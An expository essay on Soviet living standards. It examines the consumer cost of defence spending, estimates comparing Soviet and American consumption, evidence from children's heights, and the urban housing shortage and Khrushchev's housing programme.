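We could know exactly how much the Soviet Union spent on its military and still not know what households gave up. Greenslade explained why by comparing the Soviet economy with a competitive market. Suppose a gun costs $10, and the same resources could make 11 pounds of butter or four pipe wrenches. In a settled competitive market, the 11 pounds of butter would also be worth $10, and so would the four wrenches. If the wrenches were worth more, firms would move labour and metal into making them until the advantage disappeared. The opportunity cost of the gun is therefore $10, whichever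 alternative we choose.

Soviet officials decided where resources went, and large differences persisted in what the same resources were worth in different uses. The resources that made a gun might instead have made $8 worth of wrenches, or butter worth $6 or $12. The gun's opportunity cost therefore depends on which good would have been made instead.

Greenslade gave examples of how much the gain from cutting defence depended on where the resources went. When Khrushchev cut the armed forces in 1955 and sent a similar number of people to farm new land in the east, output rose by far more than defence spending fell. Military researchers would have been harder to redeploy, because civilian industry could not absorb many of them without reform. He expected that defence resources could fairly easily produce more cars and household appliances, but would soon bring diminishing returns in farming,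 roads and repair services.

Greenslade also estimated how much consumers would have gained in total if defence had been halved. At American prices, half of Soviet defence spending equalled more than 11 percent of Soviet consumption. But soldiers and weapons were cheap in the Soviet Union compared with food and textiles, so American prices overstated what those resources could have produced for consumers. At ruble prices, halving defence would have added less than 6 percent to consumption, and he thought even that might be too high.

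This estimate needs updating, because he made it when the CIA put defence at about 8 percent of GNP. By the same arithmetic, households would have gained roughly 11 to 13 percent if defence took 13–14 percent, and about a fifth on the Konoplev figure. The CIA's 1975 report gives another reason to raise the estimate. Shop prices often included a large tax, so a million rubles' worth of resources moved out of defence would have produced consumer goods that sold for well over a million. Families would have noticed a gain of this size, but it would have happened only once.

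### What the armed forces took

The military's share varied widely between industries. For 1970, the CIA calculated how much of each industry's output went to defence, including indirect uses such as the steel in a tank. These figures predate the CIA's upward revision in 1976, so the true shares were probably higher.

| Industry | Percent of output used for defence, 1970 |
|---|---|
| Machinery and metalworking | 22 |
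| Textiles, clothing and similar goods | 4 |
| Processed food | 2 |
| Agriculture | 2 |
| Construction | 1 |

Defence hurt consumers mostly by taking machinery, metals and skilled workers that could have gone into making household appliances or equipment for other industries, rather than by taking food. The CIA estimated that in 1970 the military took about 60 percent of electronics output and about 90 percent of integrated circuits.

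The CIA's *USSR Monthly Review* (1982) described this competition at individual factories. At a plant in Kharkov, production of T-64 tank engines used foundry capacity that had made locomotive engines. The country's largest railcar plant, in Nizhny Tagil, added 90,000 square metres of floor space, mainly for railcars, but T-72 tank production then took much of the foundry capacity and skilled labour, and national railcar output kept falling. The Gorky car plant added more than 300,000 square metres during the 1970s, but most of it apparently went to armoured vehicles, while truck output declined.

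These cases fit the account, although railcar and truck output could also have fallen for other reasons. They also suggest that counting rubles understates the damage, because if potatoes rot at the farm for lack of a railcar, the loss is greater than the railcar's price.

### Did defence slow the economy?

Harrison distinguishes two ways of paying for a larger army. If the leaders take the resources from consumption, living standards drop once and then grow as fast as before from a lower level. If they take them from investment, growth slows for a while and then, on standard assumptions, recovers. Defence could therefore greatly reduce household consumption every year without much affecting the growth rate.

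In its 1975 report, the CIA tried to measure the long-run cost by simulating an economy in which defence took 6 percent of GNP every year from 1951 to 1971 and the resources saved went mainly into industry and construction. GNP grew by 6.4 percent a year instead of 6.1 and was 5.5 percent larger by 1971. Over the whole period, defence spending was 80 billion rubles lower, while consumption was 418 billion higher and investment 139 billion higher. But when the analysts used a different standard formula for how labour and capital produce output, the gain in GNP fell by half. Most of the simulated cuts also came in the early 1950s, when the country was still rebuilding and new investment could be unusually productive.

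Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, found that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world after allowing for investment and education. They found some evidence, which an earlier version of the paper calls tentative, that defence contributed modestly to the poor growth. Their main explanation was that factories could not easily replace workers with machines, so each additional machine added less output than the one before.

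That explanation is disputed. In *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, Beare identified an error in Easterly and Fischer's statistical work that changed the results substantially, and they published a reply. According to Simon, in *On the Soviet-American Macroeconomic Competition*, Beare thought the data were too poor to show how easily machines could replace workers in the Soviet economy. Defence was probably not the main cause of the slowdown, but economists are less sure what the main cause was.

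### Consumer goods from defence plants

Defence plants also made household goods, including the country's television sets and most of its refrigerators. The CIA described a longstanding campaign to give these plants quotas for consumer goods, partly to keep designers and workers busy between weapons programmes. Consumers therefore got some benefit from the spare capacity that the military's priority created.

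Gorbachev wanted these plants to do much more civilian work. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Gorbachev’s Economy* reports that American experts saw a growing "conscription" of the defence industry to help the civilian economy. In 1988 the government abolished the ministry that built machinery for light industry and food processing, and gave its factories to the defence ministries. That December Gorbachev announced a cut of 500,000 troops and promised plans to convert some arms plants to civilian work.

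Households saw little benefit from the cut in military spending. The announced military budget fell from 77.3 billion rubles in 1989 to 71 billion in 1990, a saving of about 0.7 percent of GNP. Even if every ruble saved had reached households, their consumption would have risen by little more than 1 percent. The true saving may have been larger, since the budget left out subsidies. But shortages in the shops grew worse, and in 1990 the economy began to collapse.

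Harrison uses this timing to question the popular idea that the arms race bankrupted the Soviet Union. In a simple model of that idea, a country needs minimum levels of investment and military force, and enough consumption to keep people working and loyal. The country breaks down when these three needs together exceed what it can produce. Gorbachev lowered the military minimum to leave more room for the other two, but the country broke down anyway.

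The planning system was collapsing during conversion, so the results don't show clearly what consumers could gain from a smaller military. The CIA had described a more basic difficulty in 1975. It saw no reason why a tank factory could not make tractors efficiently if tractors got the same priority as tanks. But the government could give that priority to only a few civilian products at once, and a large conversion would involve many.

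## How did Soviet households live compared with others?

In the mid-1970s the average Soviet citizen consumed about a third as much as the average American, and less than people in most of Europe, including much of the Soviet bloc. But Soviet consumption per person had more than doubled since 1950, and Soviet children were, on average, much closer in height to American children than they had been before the war.

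### Counting consumption in two currencies

The standard comparison is *Consumption in the USSR* (1981) by Gertrude Schroeder and Imogene Edwards, which a committee of the US Congress published. They matched 334 goods and services between the Soviet Union and the United States and used their ruble and dollar prices to convert spending into quantities. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a Soviet citizen spends 300 rubles a year on food and an American spends $1,000. If food that costs $1 in America costs 0.60 rubles in the Soviet Union, the 300 rubles buy $500 worth of food, half of what the American buys.

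To add food, clothing and everything else into one total, they needed a single set of prices, and they could use either country's. At ruble prices, Soviet consumption per person in 1976 was 27.6 percent of the American level. At dollar prices it was 42.8 percent. Their headline figure was the geometric mean of the two:

√(27.6 × 42.8) = 34.4 percent

A made-up example with two goods shows why the two results differ so much.

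| | Soviet quantity | American quantity | Price in rubles | Price in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 6 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Appliances | 2 | 10 | 4 | 1 |

At ruble prices, the Soviet basket costs 14 (6 for food and 8 for appliances) and the American basket costs 50, so Soviet consumption is 28 percent of American. At dollar prices, the baskets cost 8 and 20, so it is 40 percent. People buy less of what is expensive where they live, so each country's own prices give the most weight to the goods it consumes least. Here, ruble prices give the most weight to appliances, where Soviet households are furthest behind.

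Economists call this the Gerschenkron effect, after Alexander Gerschenkron, who found it in American data. Dikhanov (1999), in *A Critique of CIA Estimates of Soviet Performance from the Gerschenkron Perspective*, repeats his finding that American machinery output between 1899 and 1939 rose more than fifteenfold at 1899 prices but only doubled at 1939 prices. Gerschenkron thought averaging two such figures was meaningless. They are still useful as limits, because any index with a sound economic interpretation must lie between them, as Dikhanov notes. Schroeder and Edwards's work therefore supports a range of about 28 to 43 percent, and 34.4 percent is a convenient point inside it.

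### Was a third too generous?

In December 1987 Ronald Reagan told readers of the Soviet newspaper *Izvestia* that their living standard was only a third of the American one. The émigré economist Igor Birman thought even this was too high. His book *Personal Consumption in the USSR and the USA* attacks the CIA study behind the claim. One chapter, *Methodology Employed in the CIA Study* (1989), describes the Soviet statistics the study had to use as sparse, unexplained and sometimes deliberately distorted.

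The main estimates appear in Brainerd (2006), *Reassessing the Standard of Living in the Soviet Union*.

| Estimate | Year | Soviet consumption per person, percent of US |
|---|---|---|
| Schroeder and Edwards | 1976 | 34.4 |
| Birman | 1976 | 22 |
| Soviet statistical agency | 1980 | 30–33 |
| Soviet statistical agency | 1985 | 22–26 |
| Bergson | 1985 | 28.6 |

The Bergson figure comes from *The USSR before the Fall* (1991), a review of the scholarly findings. He thought the calculations were difficult and the results predictably controversial, but still worth having.

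Birman's figure is about a third lower than Schroeder and Edwards's. This is a serious disagreement, but Schroeder and Edwards's own estimates differ by just as much depending on whether they use ruble or dollar prices. The Soviet agency's figures are surprising because it had no obvious reason to make the country look poor. Its estimate fell by about a quarter in five years. A real fall of that size would have required American consumption to grow roughly 5 percentage points a year faster than Soviet consumption. Soviet output was still growing by about 2 percent a year, so a change of method probably explains much of the drop.

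Brainerd concludes that Soviet consumption never exceeded a third of the American level and fell further behind it between the mid-1970s and mid-1980s. She thinks the true level was probably lower than most estimates, because they were unlikely to correct fully for shortages, poor quality and time spent searching for goods.

### What did shortages cost?

A price comparison gives a coat its full value even if the buyer would have preferred a bigger flat but could not get one. Collier, in *The “Welfare Standard” and Soviet Consumers*, tried to measure how much this mattered. He estimated how people in twelve market economies, mostly in Western Europe, divided their spending at different prices and incomes, then applied this pattern to Soviet prices and incomes using Schroeder and Edwards's data. The differences between predicted and actual Soviet consumption suggest where supply limited what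 people could buy and what they bought instead.

The second column below shows spending per person. The third compares relative prices with Austria's, so 139 for furniture and appliances means they cost 39 percent more, relative to food, than they did in Austria. The last column shows how the quantity would have changed if people could have bought whatever they wanted at official prices.

| Category | Rubles per person, 1976 | Price relative to food (Austria = 100) | Change if free to choose, percent |
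|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 382 | 100 | +29 |
| Drinks | 149 | 74 | −55 |
| Clothing | 159 | 133 | −45 |
| Furniture and appliances | 40 | 139 | −6 |
| Transport | 59 | 73 | +19 |
| Rent | 43 | 67 | +42 |
| Fuel and power | 19 | 30 | +56 |
| Recreation | 62 | 64 | +48 |
| Medical care | 45 | 58 | −20 |
| Education | 70 | 36 | −48 |

In the model, Soviet citizens wanted more food and housing than they could get, and spent some of the money left over on drink and clothes. They would have freely chosen what they actually bought only if food had been 38 percent more expensive and drinks 54 percent cheaper.

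The result for appliances is more surprising. According to the model, people bought about as many as they would have chosen to, given their incomes and the high prices. If so, officials kept appliances out of many homes more by pricing them high than by letting the shops run out. But the category is broad, so a surplus of unwanted radios could offset a shortage of good washing machines in the total.

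Collier found that people would give up about 12 percent of their budget to be free of these limits, or roughly 140 of the 1,151 rubles that the average person consumed in 1976. Taking 12 percent off Schroeder and Edwards's figure of 34.4 percent puts Soviet consumption at about 30 percent of the American level. This rough adjustment leaves out the hours people spent in queues, but it suggests that the mismatch between supply and demand explains a small part of the gap between Soviet and American households. Most of the gap existed because Soviet households had less to buy.

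He called these results tentative. The model applies foreign tastes to people whose incomes and choice of goods differed from those in the countries it was based on. It predicts that Soviet citizens would have bought three times as much tobacco as they did, but prices and incomes explained almost none of the variation in tobacco spending even in the original twelve countries. The high education figure reflects what the leadership chose to supply rather than how families chose to spend spare money, because the state provided most schooling free.

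### Cheap fares, free schools and secure jobs

A good comparison already includes some of the benefits that defenders of Soviet living standards could cite: low rents and fares, free schooling and medical care, and jobs that people rarely lost. Schroeder and Edwards counted education and medical care as consumption, although households paid for little of either directly. Low fares do not make Soviet consumption look smaller than it was, because a bus ride is counted at the same price in both countries, whatever the passenger paid.

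Soviet leaders did not neglect everything that households received. Education took 70 rubles of resources per person, more than furniture and appliances did and far more than Collier's model predicts. It may have fared better than housing because schools also trained the workers and engineers whom industry and the armed forces needed.

The quality of services is much harder to compare than the quality of shoes. A study that counts teachers and doctors can miss a badly equipped clinic or an excellent mathematics class. The estimates also leave out job security, which must have been worth something to Soviet workers. An American with a higher income but a real risk of unemployment might have paid a good deal for it. But Soviet workers with this security still could not easily use their wages to get a better flat. Including the value of job security would narrow the gap in living standards,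 though accounting for time spent in queues would widen it again.

### Western and Eastern Europe

Soviet households did badly even against those in countries poorer than the United States, the richest large country in the world. Schroeder (1981), in *Rural Living Standards in the Soviet Union*, put Soviet consumption per person well below that in Japan and most European countries, East and West. The Wilson Quarterly's *Soviet Life* (1985) quotes her calling Soviet living standards "drab" and worse than those in much of Eastern Europe. Only about 65 percent of Soviet households had a refrigerator in 1981.

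The comparison with Eastern Europe is the most useful because these countries also had Communist governments and had copied Soviet planning after the Second World War. If planning alone made people poor, Hungarians and Poles should have been about as badly off as Soviet citizens, but shortages seem to have been milder there. Using the same method, Collier found that people in Hungary, Poland, Romania and Yugoslavia in 1975 would have given up a smaller share of their budgets than Soviet citizens to be free of shortages.

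This is some evidence that the rulers' choices mattered as well as the planning system, but the countries differed in other ways. East Germany, usually considered the richest country in the bloc, had been an industrial region long before it had a planned economy. Hungary loosened its central planning in 1968, and Yugoslavia had abandoned the Soviet model much earlier. Most Polish farmland remained privately owned. Better or less extensive planning could therefore explain part of the East European lead.

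### Did growth reach consumers?

Schroeder estimated that real consumption per person had grown by 3.5 percent a year since 1950. Growth later slowed, and by 1985 The Wilson Quarterly put the average since 1950 at 3.4 percent a year. At that rate, the average citizen consumed about three times as much as in 1950.

According to Brainerd, Soviet output per person rose by an average of 3.3 percent a year from 1950 to 1980. This was the same rate as in the OECD, a group of mostly rich market economies, and well above the American rate of 1.9 percent. At those rates, Soviet output per person rose by half relative to American output over the thirty years. Soviet household consumption grew at least as fast as in the OECD and the United States, so Soviet households were catching up with American ones for much of this time, though from a very low starting point. Growth slowed in the 1970s. Total output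 grew by 6 percent a year in the 1950s but by only 2 percent a year in 1980–85.

Households shared in the country's growth even under a system that gave them low priority, but their share of output was still small, about 60 percent by the CIA's estimate. Comparing consumption with output gives another estimate of how much the leaders' priorities reduced consumption. Dikhanov reports a CIA estimate that Soviet GNP per person was 42.5 percent of the American level in 1990. If consumption per person was 28.6 percent of the American level, as Bergson estimated for 1985, Soviet households received about two-thirds as large a share of output as American households did. With an American-sized share, they would have consumed about 50 percent more, but still less than half as much as Americans.

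But the first international price survey to include the Soviet Union, also for 1990, put its output per person at only 31.6 percent of the American level. On that figure, the share of output that went to Soviet households was about nine-tenths of the American share, so an equal share would have raised their consumption by only about 10 percent.

| Estimate of Soviet output per person | Percent of US | Consumption as percent of US if households got the American share |
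|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1990 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| International price survey, 1990 | 31.6 | 31.6 |

Both calculations are rough because they combine figures for different years and use different sets of prices, but they suggest that low output explains most of the gap with America. The leaders' priorities may also have caused some of that low output, for example by putting decades of investment into heavy industry that produced poor returns.

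### What children's heights show

Because Soviet prices and statistics are hard to use, Brainerd used body measurements to study living standards. Children who eat badly or are often ill grow more slowly. Genes cause differences in height within a population, but living conditions explain nearly all the difference in average height between most populations. She collected surveys in which Soviet researchers had measured schoolchildren from the 1910s to the 1980s, and compared the averages with American growth charts. A child at the 10th percentile of these charts is taller than only 10 percent of American children of the same age and sex.

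During the First World War and the civil war that followed, boys in Moscow and St Petersburg, who were probably the best-fed children in the country, averaged between the 3rd and 5th percentiles for height. Heights fell again in the famine of 1932–33, and children in these two cities did not rise above the 20th percentile before the Second World War.

Between about 1945 and 1965, the average Soviet child's height rose quickly, from roughly the 10th percentile to the 40th. This happened in every republic in the data and across Russia's regions, where the surveys covered more than 235,000 urban boys. Rural boys' average height also rose, but more slowly. In Moscow, ten-year-old boys went from the 21st percentile in 1948 to the 50th in 1959.

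Adults' heights confirm the trend. Brainerd used Russian household surveys from the 1990s to compare people by year of birth. Between the cohorts born in 1940 and 1970, men gained about 1.8 centimetres per decade and women 1.3. Russian men born in the late 1960s averaged about 177 centimetres, the same as American men, and Russian women were about a centimetre taller than American women. By contrast, American men's average height had fallen by more than 3 centimetres between 1830 and 1880, as the United States industrialised. Short Russian men gained almost as much as tall ones, with heights rising 1.5 centimetres per decade at the 10th percentile and 1.8 at the 90th.

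Soviet people could grow as tall as Americans while consuming a third as much because height responds strongly to income only when people are very poor. Once children have enough food and protection from disease, more income adds much less height, and a car, a larger flat or a choice of shoes adds none. The postwar Soviet Union seems to have been good at providing the basics for growing children and much worse at providing other goods. Public health care contributed to height as well as diet, so heights do not reflect only what families could buy.

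Researchers also sometimes left children who looked malnourished out of the surveys, which makes the average heights too high. Heights rose during the Second World War, when city dwellers were eating less. Brainerd suggests that rationing may have shared food more equally, that children may have caught up after the war, or that smaller and weaker children may have died. Such deaths would have raised the average height without making the survivors better off.

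The improvement in physical growth stopped around 1970. Ten-year-old boys in Moscow had slipped back to the 43rd percentile for height by 1983, and adult heights show no clear gain for people born after 1970. Yet official and Western statistics both show consumption still rising in the 1970s. Military spending may have taken resources from households in this period, but Brainerd lacked the data to test this. In the published version of the study, Brainerd (2010) judged that Soviet physical growth still compared well with that of other European countries.

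### Did people live better in the 1930s?

Economists mostly agree that Soviet consumption grew after 1950. They disagree much more about the first decade of planning, when Stalin put enormous resources into heavy industry. The traditional view, based largely on Bergson's work of the 1950s and 1960s, is that consumption per person fell or at best did not rise. Allen (1998), in *The Standard of Living in the Soviet Union, 1928–1940*, calculated instead that it rose by 27 percent between 1928 and 1937. He credited the difference to newer evidence and better ways to construct index numbers.

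Even on his figures, only townspeople and those who moved to towns gained. Migration to towns can raise average consumption even if people who stay where they are consume no more than before. Suppose townspeople consume twice as much as peasants and neither group's consumption per person changes. If the urban share of the population rises from 15 to 33 percent, as it did between 1913 and 1939, average consumption rises by about 16 percent. The migrants in this example are better off, but many real migrants had little choice. Davies, Harrison and colleagues (2018) write in *The Soviet economy* that famine drove millions of peasants from the countryside in the early 1930s.

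The choice of years also affects the comparison. Davies and colleagues find that output per person was 60 percent higher in 1939 than in 1913, but that all of the increase came between 1932 and 1937. Comparing 1928 with 1937 therefore ends at the high point of the decade and skips a famine that killed up to six million people. Consumption per person also excludes the dead, because it is averaged over the living population.

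Allen argued more generally, using a growth model, that heavy investment in industry was compatible with rising consumption. The claim that building the factories required Soviet peasants to suffer as they did is harder to support. Allen thought the terror that accompanied collectivisation (the forced merging of peasant farms) had added only a little to growth. Critics reply that he reached this result by assuming that farm output would have grown steadily without collectivisation.

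Archival data avoid some of these disputes, because Soviet statisticians kept surveying household budgets throughout the Stalin years without publishing the results. Hessler's *Appendix D. Household budget data and consumption trends* draws on surveys of what workers and peasants ate, wore and spent. They show repeated crises followed by recoveries, which fits the famine and the better years after it more closely than a single figure for the decade can. The surveys missed many of the urban poor, including servants, self-employed craftsmen and the unemployed, and people often wrote down suspiciously round numbers. Hessler still trusts them more than estimates from theoretical models, since the same flaws persisted from one survey to the next and should distort the trend in consumption less than its level.

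## Why did city families wait so long for a flat?

In 1926 the average Soviet city dweller had 5.8 square metres of living space. In 1961, the year the country put the first person into orbit, the figure was almost the same. City populations had grown rapidly, and for most of that time the leaders gave housing few of the resources it needed to keep up. They made housing a higher priority in the 1950s, and new housing more than doubled within five years. Housing is therefore a good test of what planners could do for households once leaders ranked them higher.

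"Living space" meant living rooms and bedrooms. The official sanitary norm was 9 square metres per person, which left out kitchens, bathrooms and passages, according to Kopp's *Housing for the Masses* (1981). Other Soviet figures are for total floor space, and writers often confuse the two. The CIA's *Prospects for Construction of Housing in the USSR 1961-65* (1961) puts living space at about 65 percent of total floor space, and the table uses this ratio to convert the figures for 1961, 1980 and 1988.

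| Year | Living space per city dweller, square metres | Difference from the norm of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1926 | 5.8 | −3.2 |
| 1950 | 5.0 | −4.0 |
| 1958 | 5.1 | −3.9 |
| 1961 | 5.7 | −3.3 |
| 1980 | 8.5 | −0.5 |
| 1982 | 9.0 | 0 |
| 1988 (whole country) | 9.7 | +0.7 |

The figures for 1926, 1961 and 1980 come from Siegelbaum's *Housing Construction under Khrushchev*. He describes all three as living space, but the last two (8.8 and 13.0 before conversion) fit the other estimates only if they are total floor space. The 1950 and 1982 figures come from *The Quality of Life in the Soviet Union* (Ellison, Johnson and Raynes, 1984), which summarises research by the political scientist Henry Morton. The 1958 figure comes from the CIA. In late 1988 a Soviet construction official put the housing stock at 4.3 billion square metres of floor space. The last row divides that total by the whole population,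 so it includes villages.

The CIA also made rough estimates of housing space in other countries. People had about 15 square metres each in West Germany in 1956, 20 to 22.5 in Britain, and 28 in the United States in 1960. People in Czechoslovakia, which also had a planned economy, had 11, about twice the Soviet figure.

### How the cities filled up

From 1928 Soviet leaders put most investment into industry, and millions of peasants moved to the cities to work in it. The urban population roughly doubled between 1926 and 1939, to 56 million. Yet the living space in publicly owned city housing was about the same in 1940 as in 1929, because new building barely replaced the housing that wore out. The average number of people per room rose from 2.71 in 1926 to 3.91 in 1940, according to the historian David Hoffmann's figures, quoted in *Good people live in bathtubs* (Sean's Russia Blog, 2009).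 In Magnitogorsk, a new steel city in the Urals, about half the residents in the late 1930s lived in barracks and another quarter in dugouts.

The Second World War made the housing shortage worse. The Soviet government later estimated that the war had destroyed 70 million square metres of living space and left 25 million people homeless. Even so, housing received only 20 percent of state construction spending in 1946–50.

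Planners could neglect housing for so long partly because doing so did not stop production. A steelworks had to shut down if it ran out of coal, but it could keep running while its workers slept in barracks.

### Life in a communal apartment

After the 1917 revolution, city authorities took over large private flats and moved in extra families, often one to a room. By the mid-1930s, these communal apartments housed about 68 percent of Leningrad's population, according to Times Higher Education's account of work by the anthropologist Ilya Utekhin. Many families were glad to get a room in one, because the alternative was a dormitory or barracks.

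Each family had its own room and shared the kitchen, bathroom and toilet. Siegelbaum mentions up to four families sharing an apartment, while NHPR's *How Russia's Shared Kitchens Helped Shape Soviet Politics* describes seven or more in Moscow. Colgate University hosts an online museum of such apartments in Leningrad, now St Petersburg. Most of its photographs date from after the Soviet period, but the arrangements are old. In one apartment, everyone washed dishes and brushed their teeth at the only sink. The residents posted a cleaning rota in the kitchen and lists of what each household owed for electricity and the telephone. One elderly woman kept a padlock on her kitchen cupboard. Seven people had once lived in a single room, which they had partitioned into three.

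Neighbours who had not chosen each other needed exact rules for sharing costs. The Independent describes a corridor with nine light switches wired to nine meters, so each household paid only for the light it used. *In it together*, on Johnson's Russia List, reports that residents also kept their own soap and toilet seats.

### The 1957 programme

After Stalin's death in 1953, Malenkov increased spending on housing. Khrushchev thought that making the parts in factories would make housing much cheaper to build, so the original plan for 1956–60 called for almost twice as much housing as in the previous five years, with only about 50 percent more funds. Results in 1956 were poor, and the leaders had to choose between building less and spending more.

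They decided to pay more, partly for political reasons. On 31 July 1957 the party and government issued a decree promising to end the housing shortage within 10 to 12 years. It greatly increased funds for state housing but left the amount to be built almost unchanged, and it raised the target for self-built houses by a third.

| Year | State and cooperative housing, million square metres | Private housing, million square metres | Housing as percent of state construction spending |
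|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 25.0 | 8.4 | 25 (average for 1951–55) |
| 1956 | 29.5 | 11.5 | 26 |
| 1957 | 38.5 | 13.5 | 32 |
| 1958 | 46.7 | 24.5 | 33 |
| 1959 | 53.2 | 27.2 | 31 |
| 1960 | 58.0 | 27.0 | not available |

Total housing construction rose from 33.4 million square metres in 1955 to 85 million in 1960, though a small part of the increase in private housing came from a change in what statisticians counted. According to Siegelbaum, housing's share of all investment reached a record 23.5 percent in 1956–60.

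Builders produced more housing because they got more money, workers and materials, not because they became more efficient. In 1958–60 state housing needed about 35 percent of the cement and 30 percent of the workers available for construction. A square metre of living space cost about a third more in 1956 than in 1953, and the cost rose another 4 percent in 1957. Over 1956–60 costs ran at least 25 percent above plan. Most of the new buildings were brick. Large factory-made panels, the method now most associated with Khrushchev, accounted for less than 3 percent of state housing in 1960.

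Some heavy industry projects fell behind in these years, and the CIA thought housing's high priority was probably an indirect cause. Housing took less from the armed forces, because they used little of the construction industry's output and housing needed only about 3 percent of construction steel.

### The families who built for themselves

Private builders put up 31 percent of new urban housing in 1956–60. They worked in their spare time, and about half took state loans of up to 10,000 rubles at 2 percent interest. But in the autumn of 1960 the government stopped the loans, and party newspapers attacked private housing for encouraging a "private-property psychology". In 1981–86 individual builders built only about 6 percent of new housing.

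The government had some practical reasons to discourage private building. Scattered houses cost more to connect to water and power, and officials could not easily fit spare-time builders into a plan. But the country had enough materials for these builders, who used mainly wood, stone and brick. State builders were expected to need less wood and brick as they switched to concrete. People had the money too. The CIA estimated that deposits in savings banks were seven to eight times what a year of private building would cost. Families were offering their own labour and savings to reduce the shortage, so neither inefficient planning nor the cost of defence explains why the leaders discouraged them.

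### Flats from a factory

Panel building spread during the 1960s. Factory workers cast reinforced concrete panels as tall as a storey and 20 to 30 centimetres thick, compared with more than 60 centimetres for a typical brick wall. Trucks took the panels to the site, where a crane lifted them into place and workers welded them together and sealed the joints. Crews could assemble one Moscow design in 12 working days, and a Leningrad crew reportedly put up a building in five, though fitting out the flats took additional time.

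The standard block had five storeys because designers thought anything taller would need a lift. To save money they also left out rubbish chutes, combined the bathroom and toilet, and lowered the minimum ceiling height to 2.5 metres. Kitchens were 5 to 6 square metres.

The seven-year plan for 1959–65 called for 10 million state flats with 424 million square metres of floor space, an average of 42.4 each. If 65 percent of that was living space, each flat would have 27.6 square metres of it, or 6.9 per person for a family of four. Such a family could therefore get a new flat and still have less than the sanitary norm of 9 square metres per person. The CIA pointed out that the government might declare the shortage over once every household had its own flat, which would be easier than meeting the norm.

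The Wilson Quarterly reports that Khrushchev asked whether it was better to build a thousand adequate flats or 700 good ones. If a thousand families are waiting, building the good ones leaves 300 of them in shared rooms. Choosing more and smaller flats was reasonable, but neighbours could hear each other through the walls, the flats lost heat, and some new districts had no proper shops for years. Builders also did poor finishing work, partly because officials were under pressure to hand over unfinished buildings.

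Up to 1960, panel housing cost more than planners had expected. The factories that made the panels opened late, and sixty plants were producing equipment for them with almost no coordination. This early evidence is against the common claim that the blocks cost about 30 percent less than Stalin-era housing, though they may have done so eventually.

Using one standard design suited planners because it reduced what they needed to know. They could calculate the materials required by multiplying the cement, pipes and window frames in one flat by the number of flats. They also did not need to study families' tastes, since almost any separate flat was better than a shared one. Shoes are harder to plan this way because a large supply is of little use in the wrong sizes.

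Standard designs were also hard to change. Many factories could make panels for only one or two types of building, and Moscow kept building the five-storey blocks until 1972, years after architects had begun to criticise them. *Recent Reforms in the Soviet Housing Construction Process* (Morton, 1979) describes a seller's market in construction, which gave the industry little reason to improve. Layouts eventually improved. According to *Making a Home on the Neva*, a standard two-room flat of the 1970s and 1980s had a separate toilet and rooms of about 17 and 11 square metres, which met the norm for a family of three.

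### How a family got a flat

Most city families got a flat through a waiting list run by the local council or an employer. Colgate University's *The waiting list for housing* explains that once officials accepted a family, the state was obliged to house it, though not immediately. In the 1960s a family could generally join only if it had five square metres or less per person. The rules varied by city and changed over time. In the 1980s, according to The Wilson Quarterly, Leningrad gave priority to long-term residents with less than seven square metres per person.

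In 1974, 180,000 families were on Moscow's housing waiting lists, or 7.8 percent of the city's population. About 70 percent were on preferred lists and might get a flat within a few years. The rest could expect to wait ten years or more. Actual demand was higher, because officials often refused to list single people who wanted to leave their parents. People outside a big city could rarely join its list, because they needed a residence permit to live there and couldn't get one without already having somewhere to live.

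Employers mattered especially in the country's new towns, of which there were more than 1,000, because large enterprises financed and controlled most housing there. A worker in one of these towns might have to choose a job for the flat that came with it, and families whose employers ranked high were likely to get a flat sooner. Some people, including military and secret police officers, could legally skip the queue.

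Better-off families could join a housing cooperative. Colgate University's *Housing in the USSR* says these were for people with too much space to join the ordinary waiting list, though for many years they could have no more than nine square metres each. Until 1977 a two-room cooperative flat cost about 11,100 rubles, including a deposit of 5,000. The deposit then rose to 6,500 rubles, more than three years' pay for an industrial worker earning 175 rubles a month. Demand still far exceeded supply, and getting a flat in a good location could require a bribe of 1,000 rubles.

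Families could also exchange homes. A divorced couple might swap one large room for two small ones in different apartments. Some exchanges involved many households. The physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov spent a year arranging one with 17 people and five flats, but a Moscow district council vetoed it. According to The Wilson Quarterly, the official reason was that one woman already had six square metres more than the legal norm and would gain another three-quarters of a square metre. Ellison and colleagues think the real reason was probably political.

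### Cheap rents and too few homes

A family that reached the front of the queue paid very little. The average state rent was about 9 rubles a month, or 20 with heating, electricity and other charges. A single sublet room in a city centre could cost 50 rubles or more. The CIA calculated that building an average private house cost as much as 60 years' rent on a typical new state flat.

Low rents lengthened the queue, just as low prices did for coats. An elderly couple with a spare room saved almost nothing by moving somewhere smaller, and everyone had reason to ask for more space. Higher rents would have freed some rooms, but they could not have given every family a home, because there were fewer homes than households. According to unpublished Soviet figures, the cities were short of 7.4 million homes in 1970. The shortage may have been as high as 9.6 million, which would mean 128 households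 for every 100 homes.

The Soviet Union built about 2.2 million homes a year from 1957, and by the early 1980s the government reported that 10 million people a year were moving into better housing through new flats or exchanges. The share of city families in communal apartments fell from 60 percent in 1960 to 20 percent in 1980, with another 5 percent of households, mostly single people, in dormitories. But new households kept forming. Between 1973 and 1982, marriages outnumbered newly built homes by over six million, though some newlyweds could move into homes left empty by deaths.

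This helps explain why so many people were still waiting in the 1980s, when average living space had reached the norm of 9 square metres per person. The average could meet the norm while some families still had no flat of their own. In some cities, including Leningrad, almost a third of residents were on a housing list.

In 1986 Gorbachev and the party promised every family a separate flat or house by 2000. The state construction committee calculated that this would take about 2.2 billion square metres of new housing over 15 years, or nearly 150 million a year. Builders completed 650 million in the first five years, an average of 130 million a year. They might still have caught up, but the Soviet Union then broke up and construction fell sharply.

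### What did a higher ranking achieve?

The growth in housing construction in the late 1950s is good evidence that housing had been scarce because the leaders had given it low priority. Construction rose about two and a half times in five years, even though planners were using much the same methods as before, unit costs were higher, and panel construction had barely begun. The evidence is imperfect because the regional councils that ran industry from 1957 may have cared more about housing than the ministries had. Private builders also contributed about a third of the increase, so state planning accounts for only part of it.

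Housing's priority did not last. The seven-year plan cut its share of state construction spending from 33 percent in 1958 to 27 percent, and kept annual building during 1961–65 close to the 1961 level. The CIA estimated that the country would have to build about 20 percent more than planned to reach the norm of 9 square metres by 1970, and thought the construction industry could do this without endangering other major goals. Living space did not reach the norm until about 1982.

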